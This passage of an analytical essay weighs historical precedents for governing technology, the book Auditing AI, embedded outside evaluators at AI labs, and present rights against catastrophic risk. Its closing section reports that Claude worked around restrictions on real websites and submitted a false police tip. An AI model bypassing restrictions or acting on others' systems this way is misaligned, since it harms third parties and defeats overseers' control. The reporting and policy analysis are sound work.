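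The omission weakens the claim considerably. Elected legislators outlawed much of the private testing that the essay treats as out of control, and the federal act leaves stricter state laws in place. However, Congress passed the act 67 years after Larson's first case, and it does not cover federal, state or local government agencies. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that democratic control came late to private workplaces and mostly did not extend to the government's own use of the polygraph.

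Scientific review had some effect even in government. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences questioned the polygraph's accuracy, and in 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using the test to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). Aidinoff and Kaiser mention the National Academies' review only for its part in keeping polygraphs out of court. The fuller history fits their recommendations better than their account does, because it includes a law and a review that both changed practice.

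### Facial recognition

Aidinoff and Kaiser contrast the polygraph with fingerprinting, which has had standards and training for decades. In 2004 a mistaken fingerprint match put an Oregon lawyer in jail over the Madrid train bombings, and expert panels responded by reassessing the science and updating the procedures. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that facial recognition has developed more like the polygraph. Police departments across the United States, they write, can buy it with "no regulation, standardization, or oversight." The 2024 budget-office memo did not change this for local police.

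Their main evidence on accuracy is a test that NIST published in December 2019, which the shorter essay calls recent. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Such an algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold the system's owner chose, the system reports a match. A false positive is a reported match between two different people.

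False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men. Aidinoff and Kaiser report the main result correctly but leave out two qualifications. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference between groups. Both findings suggest that developers can reduce these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which tracks newer algorithms, cites a shortage of training images of a group as one possible cause.

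Later tests found progress, but not for every system. A 2022 NIST follow-up found that bias had decreased, though it was hard to measure by how much, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) reported large gains in accuracy, but warned against the continued use of old algorithms and listed demographic differences among the caveats. In his results, one algorithm that compared men aged 20 to 35 with other men from the same country wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 for Poland and one in 1,550 for Ghana, a fifteenfold difference.

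The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system of London's Metropolitan Police in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between groups at the settings the force used, ID Tech Wire reported, but an imbalance appeared at lower match thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

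The laboratory also examined a different tool, which searches more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to news reports collected by the AI Incident Database in late 2025, the tool at a lower setting wrongly produced a candidate in 0.04 percent of searches for white subjects who were not in the database, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. The false positive rate for Black women was 9.9 percent.

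Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In choosing the software, the police were also choosing between more leads and fewer false accusations. Aidinoff found similar moral choices in Mississippi's welfare computers, though he does not appear to have commented on the British case. The Home Office said it had since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

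Britain already had outside oversight, but the overseers had not been told about the bias in the facial recognition technology. The ICO, the country's data regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, yet it learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, concluded that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards. The oversight Aidinoff and Kaiser want would probably need a legal duty to hand over test results, a requirement they do not discuss.

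Making error rates more equal would not prevent every wrongful arrest. In some investigations the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however weak the resemblance. Grother and colleagues note that differences in the algorithm's false positive rates then do not matter, and the outcome depends on how well a person judges the list. Aidinoff and Kaiser likewise blame the wrongful arrests of Black men partly on police who did not look for further evidence after a match.

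### The three principles

Aidinoff and Kaiser present three principles as lessons of all the cases together, although each principle is based more on some cases than on others.

Self-policing is not enough, because researchers are bad at predicting how the public and governments will react to their inventions. Szilard's plan for nuclear secrecy is the best evidence, since he could not enforce it and did not foresee its effect in Moscow. Larson did not foresee the lie detector craze either.

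**Oversight must extend beyond the research community.** This claim rests mainly on the Cambridge case, and the nuclear case complicates it. An elected Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, and neither the FBI nor a House committee belonged to the research community. Outsiders can shut down a debate as well as open one up. The public meetings and the residents' real power over the result seem to have been what mattered in Cambridge.

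Specialists and members of the public should regularly review both the technology and how people use it. Fingerprinting is the best evidence for this, and the Energy Department's change of policy on polygraphs would have been another good example. Aidinoff and Kaiser add that reviews work best when they build on existing civil rights. The Blueprint takes a similar approach, though neither version of the essay mentions the Blueprint.

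### What the choice of cases can prove

Three cases can refute a simple story, such as the one in which Asilomar alone made gene splicing safe, but they cannot establish the claim in both versions that self-policing by experts is "never enough." This is especially so when the people making the argument picked the cases. The two historians give no reason for choosing these three beyond the range of scales involved, and they include no example of experts governing themselves well.

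Other precedents lead to other lessons. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, uses steamboat safety laws, the American food and drug laws of 1906 and the Red Flag Acts. It concludes that regulation succeeds only with technical expertise, centralized oversight and rules that can adapt. Adaptable rules are close to recurring review, but centralized oversight is nearly the opposite of what happened in Cambridge.

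Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI. He asks which kind of governance suits which conditions, while Aidinoff and Kaiser look for principles that apply everywhere. If AI proves dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is the better model. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most of the governing to the private sector, as they did with the internet.

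Of these cases, the internet is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about self-policing. Its engineers developed standards openly, by publishing proposals and inviting comments, while the US government provided money and mostly stayed out of design decisions. Vermeer thinks this may be a best case for governance led by the private sector. Aidinoff has written about the politics of the internet in the 1990s, but he and Kaiser do not consider the internet as a precedent here. They could respond by citing Vermeer's concession that a different early design for internet addresses might have made censorship by authoritarian governments harder.

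The RAND study also explains Asilomar differently. Vermeer thinks the moratorium held because the researchers were few, shared the same norms and were discussing fairly narrow technical risks. Biologists later failed to reach the same agreement about editing human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, for which a court sent him to prison. An open call in 2023 for a pause in AI development failed at once, and many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer therefore shares Aidinoff and Kaiser's doubts about voluntary pauses in AI. He thinks agreement about the risks is missing, while they emphasize public participation, and an AI pause could easily lack both.

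A more serious problem with the Cambridge example is that AI models cross borders easily. The city could enforce its ordinance because inspectors could visit a laboratory, and scientists who disliked the rules would have had to move. A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad. Encryption is a closer precedent in this respect. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad obtained it anyway, American companies lost business, and the weaker versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

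Local rules apply better to the use of AI than to its development. A city cannot stop a company elsewhere from training a face recognition model, but it can decide whether its own police may use one, at what match threshold and with what checks. A state can do the same for an algorithm that cuts home care. Neither can do much about a model that is dangerous wherever someone runs it, and Aidinoff and Kaiser do not propose an institution that could.

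## Auditing AI, and the choice between present rights and future risks

A city choosing a match threshold for its police, or a state checking an algorithm before it cuts anyone's home care, has to find out how the software behaves. *Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this, often without the developer's help. MIT Press published the short book in April and made it free to read online. Its eleven authors call themselves the Marquand House Collective, after the house in Princeton where they met in 2024. They include computer scientists, a journalist, a civil liberties advocate and Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint. Their names are in alphabetical order, which doesn't indicate which parts Aidinoff wrote, and the book's arguments are the group's.

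### How an audit works

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes the collective's definition of an AI audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. An auditor therefore needs a standard as well as a measurement. An auditor of a hiring program, for example, can count how many men and women it selects, but also has to say what result would be acceptable. That standard can come from a law, a professional norm or the vendor's own promises.

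One of the book's examples is SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines developed around 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from the results travel agents saw, and they collected data on the pattern. Those search results were enough evidence without SABRE's code. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983. Robert Crandall, American's president, testified that favoring his own flights was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place," according to HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book. The board eventually banned this kind of "display bias."

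Most AI auditors still work from the outside. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, one of the eleven, traces the method to the 1960s, when social scientists tested whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. A company under a financial audit must hand over its records, but an AI company usually has no such duty. Metaxa and the other authors hope regulators will create one.

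Metaxa's group recently audited chatbots on abortion law. The researchers compiled the rules in every state, collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions people might ask, and checked the answers against those rules. Average accuracy was about 78 percent, but it was 99 percent in Vermont and 44 percent in North Dakota, and generally lower in states with more restrictions. The average alone therefore obscures how poorly chatbots serve the users who face the greatest legal danger. The group also estimates that more than 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time. That estimate is less reliable because it seems to start from the number of pregnancies, and not every pregnant person asks a chatbot.

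Diakopoulos, drawing on the book, writes that strong audits are clear about the questions asked, the thresholds used and where the data fall short. Auditors can test a system before its release, which suits rare or high-risk situations, or study what it has done in use.

### Hiring software that prefers men

The publisher's description in ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released* lists hiring software that favors men among the book's main cases, along with drones that mistakenly target civilians and false arrests after facial recognition errors. It does not name the software, but an Amazon recruiting program fits the description. Amazon specialists reportedly began building the program in 2014 and found by 2015 that it consistently favored men, according to HR Brew's *Eliminating bias from automated recruiting is easier said than done* (2022).

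The figures in this table are invented. They show what an auditor might find before and after a vendor repairs such a program.

| Invented example | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Advanced to interview before the repair | 60 (30%) | 36 (18%) |
| Advanced to interview after the repair | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants advanced after the repair | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |

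Before the repair, the women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's (18/30). Federal enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages one group. The auditor should also check whether chance could explain the gap. If the program ignored sex, a gap this large would appear less than one time in 100. With only 50 men and 50 women, it would appear roughly one time in five, and the auditor should report the result as uncertain.

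A low ratio does not show what caused it, so the auditor could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. If the program gives both résumés in each pair the same score, the name is not affecting the scores. The program could still be lowering scores for something that appears more often on women's résumés, such as a women's sports team.

The employer can then stop using the program, demand a repair, or keep using it and risk a lawsuit. Metaxa would like people to ask for audit reports before they sign a contract for an AI service. In the invented example, the vendor repairs the program and the selection rates become equal. But a qualified man now has a 90 percent chance of an interview and a qualified woman only 60 percent, because the program equalized the rates partly by advancing 30 unqualified women.

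An auditor who looked only at selection rates would pass the repaired program. A New York City law has required roughly this kind of audit since 2023. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must publish how often applicants of each race and sex advance. The ACLU of Florida calls these reports incomplete evaluations of discrimination and notes that the law covers only some types of tool. Metaxa thinks the law has many limitations but is a start. Even a more complete audit would require choosing among criteria for fairness, because no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient, as the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* explains. That choice takes moral reasoning and knowledge of the field.

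### What an audit cannot settle

A system can also perform well at a badly chosen task. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recall a 2019 study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an auditor who arrives after an institution has chosen the goal may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who set the goal, who gains from it and who can contest the result.

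This is close to Aidinoff's complaint about Mississippi, where officials turned a question about who should pay for poor children into a payment setting. The book's kidney example partly answers that complaint. Auditors of Life Years from Transplant, a formula for prioritizing kidney patients, questioned the choice of predictors as well as the results, and measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race. So an audit can examine a system's goal if somebody gives the auditor a broad enough question.

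Auditors cannot enforce their findings either. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, a French review of the book, recounts how ProPublica's journalists showed in 2016 that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by race. Facebook kept saying that it had fixed the problem, and audits kept finding new evidence of discrimination. The Justice Department did not reach a settlement until 2022, when Facebook paid about $115,000, removed the feature at fault and accepted regular independent audits. The collective presents such cases as proof that audits protect fairness and democracy. Guillaud concludes instead that audits are slow and difficult and lead to little punishment, though he knows of nothing better. The payment was trivial for Facebook, but removing the feature was worthwhile, and that required a government department with the power to sue.

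### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Two leading AI companies have begun to give some outside evaluators inside access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares these arrangements with the outside audits that Metaxa describes.

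| | Outside audit | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Usually not the company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the auditor may see | What the system produces for users | Internal systems, much as an employee would | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| What the auditor may publish | Findings, without the company's approval | Findings, without a company veto but with redactions that Anthropic can require | Findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

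METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. By contrast, anyone with a chatbot and a knowledge of state law could repeat the abortion study.

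In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had already answered no in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner.

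Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology and formerly a leader of responsible-AI work at Meta, also thinks outside testing alone will not make the most advanced models safe. Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument against self-policing seems likewise to support legally guaranteed access, though this is an inference from their history.

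### Rights before speculative risk?

Most of the cases in *Auditing AI* involve harm that has already happened. METR's report on AI research covers a subject that worries people mainly because of what it could lead to. Auditors, legislators and funders have limited time, so they have to decide how much to give to speculative risks, meaning possible future harms with little or no record.

Aidinoff's view is not clear. A search found no statements by him on catastrophic or existential risk, though it may have missed some. When his co-authors talk about the book, they mostly discuss present uses of AI. In *Book*, his announcement of its publication, Matias mentions the fear that AI will worsen the world's injustices, and hopes AI will one day be as dependable as the food supply became after decades of reform. Neither he nor Metaxa ranks present harms above a possible catastrophe. Aidinoff's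 work implies that governments should start from rights people already have, but it does not imply indifference to catastrophe, since he and Kaiser chose nuclear weapons as their first precedent.

The case for putting rights first is partly about evidence. An auditor can compare hiring software with employment law and later check whether a repair worked, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that focusing on such forecasts distracts from harms people can observe today, and that low-confidence, long-range forecasts should be dismissed. Courts and agencies can also act on findings about existing rights, as the Justice Department did with Facebook. HASTAC's reviewer calls talk of the end of the world a sales pitch that makes people passive. A sales motive is hard to prove, but people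 who think a disaster is inevitable have less reason to ask for an audit.

On the other side, some harms would be too large to learn from afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a one in 1,000 chance of killing ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a government that counted only documented harms would count none of them. If the chance is really one in a billion, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death, and the government would be right to spend its money on addressing harms from hiring software instead. Much of the disagreement is about what to do when nobody can tell which number is closer. The forum essay recommends dismissing the forecast, which amounts to choosing the second number, but doubts about a forecast of disaster don't justify confidence that the technology is safe.

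People also tend to make rights claims only after the harm is done. The home-care client in the Blueprint's example lost the care before anyone explained the algorithm, and Facebook's settlement came six years after the first exposé. After an irreversible disaster, there might be no one left to compensate. Defenders of rights can reply that the first of the Blueprint's five principles requires testing before use. Testing helps, but testers still have to decide which harms to look for, and past injuries are a poor basis for predicting new ones.

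In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says he thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. He thinks the more basic danger is the power such an AI would give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. A model that treated every group equally, gave clear explanations of its outputs and accurately helped someone build a weapon could pass most of the audits in this section.

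The history Aidinoff and Kaiser recount suggests that governments can combine the two approaches. The Cambridge rules for recombinant DNA dealt with a speculative risk, and residents still won a say in advance. For AI, governments might test the few most capable models for catastrophic dangers before release and audit ordinary systems in hiring or welfare against existing rights. Both kinds of auditor would benefit from the same legal access to companies, but they would compete for money and skilled staff. In most budgets, the documented harms have a stronger claim to be funded first because their remedies are better known, though that claim weakens as evidence about catastrophic risks comes in.

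### Claude on real websites

Some of that evidence came from Anthropic itself. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

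In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." As of mid-October, incidents of AI agents acting outside their instructions had occurred every week or two since late August, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026).

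The incidents therefore show that an AI agent can get around a restriction, act on other people's systems, and go unnoticed for weeks. A catastrophe resulting from such behavior is still speculative. A false tip is far less serious than a mass killing, and minor incidents do not show how likely a major one is. But they do rule out the objection that the behavior happens only in thought experiments. They also belong partly to the rights agenda, because a believable false tip could send the police after an innocent person.

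Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* objects to this way of talking. It discusses a different incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, and blames a chain of poor human decisions rather than a rogue AI. People also decided to give Claude live internet access during tests, and Anthropic could reverse that decision. This makes the risk easier to control, but it is still real, because companies under pressure to deploy agents will often face the same decision.

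An outside auditor who could see only Claude's answers to the public would probably have missed these actions, because they happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal work. The public record of AI harms depends partly on what companies look for and choose to disclose, so a risk can seem speculative because outsiders lacked the access to document it.
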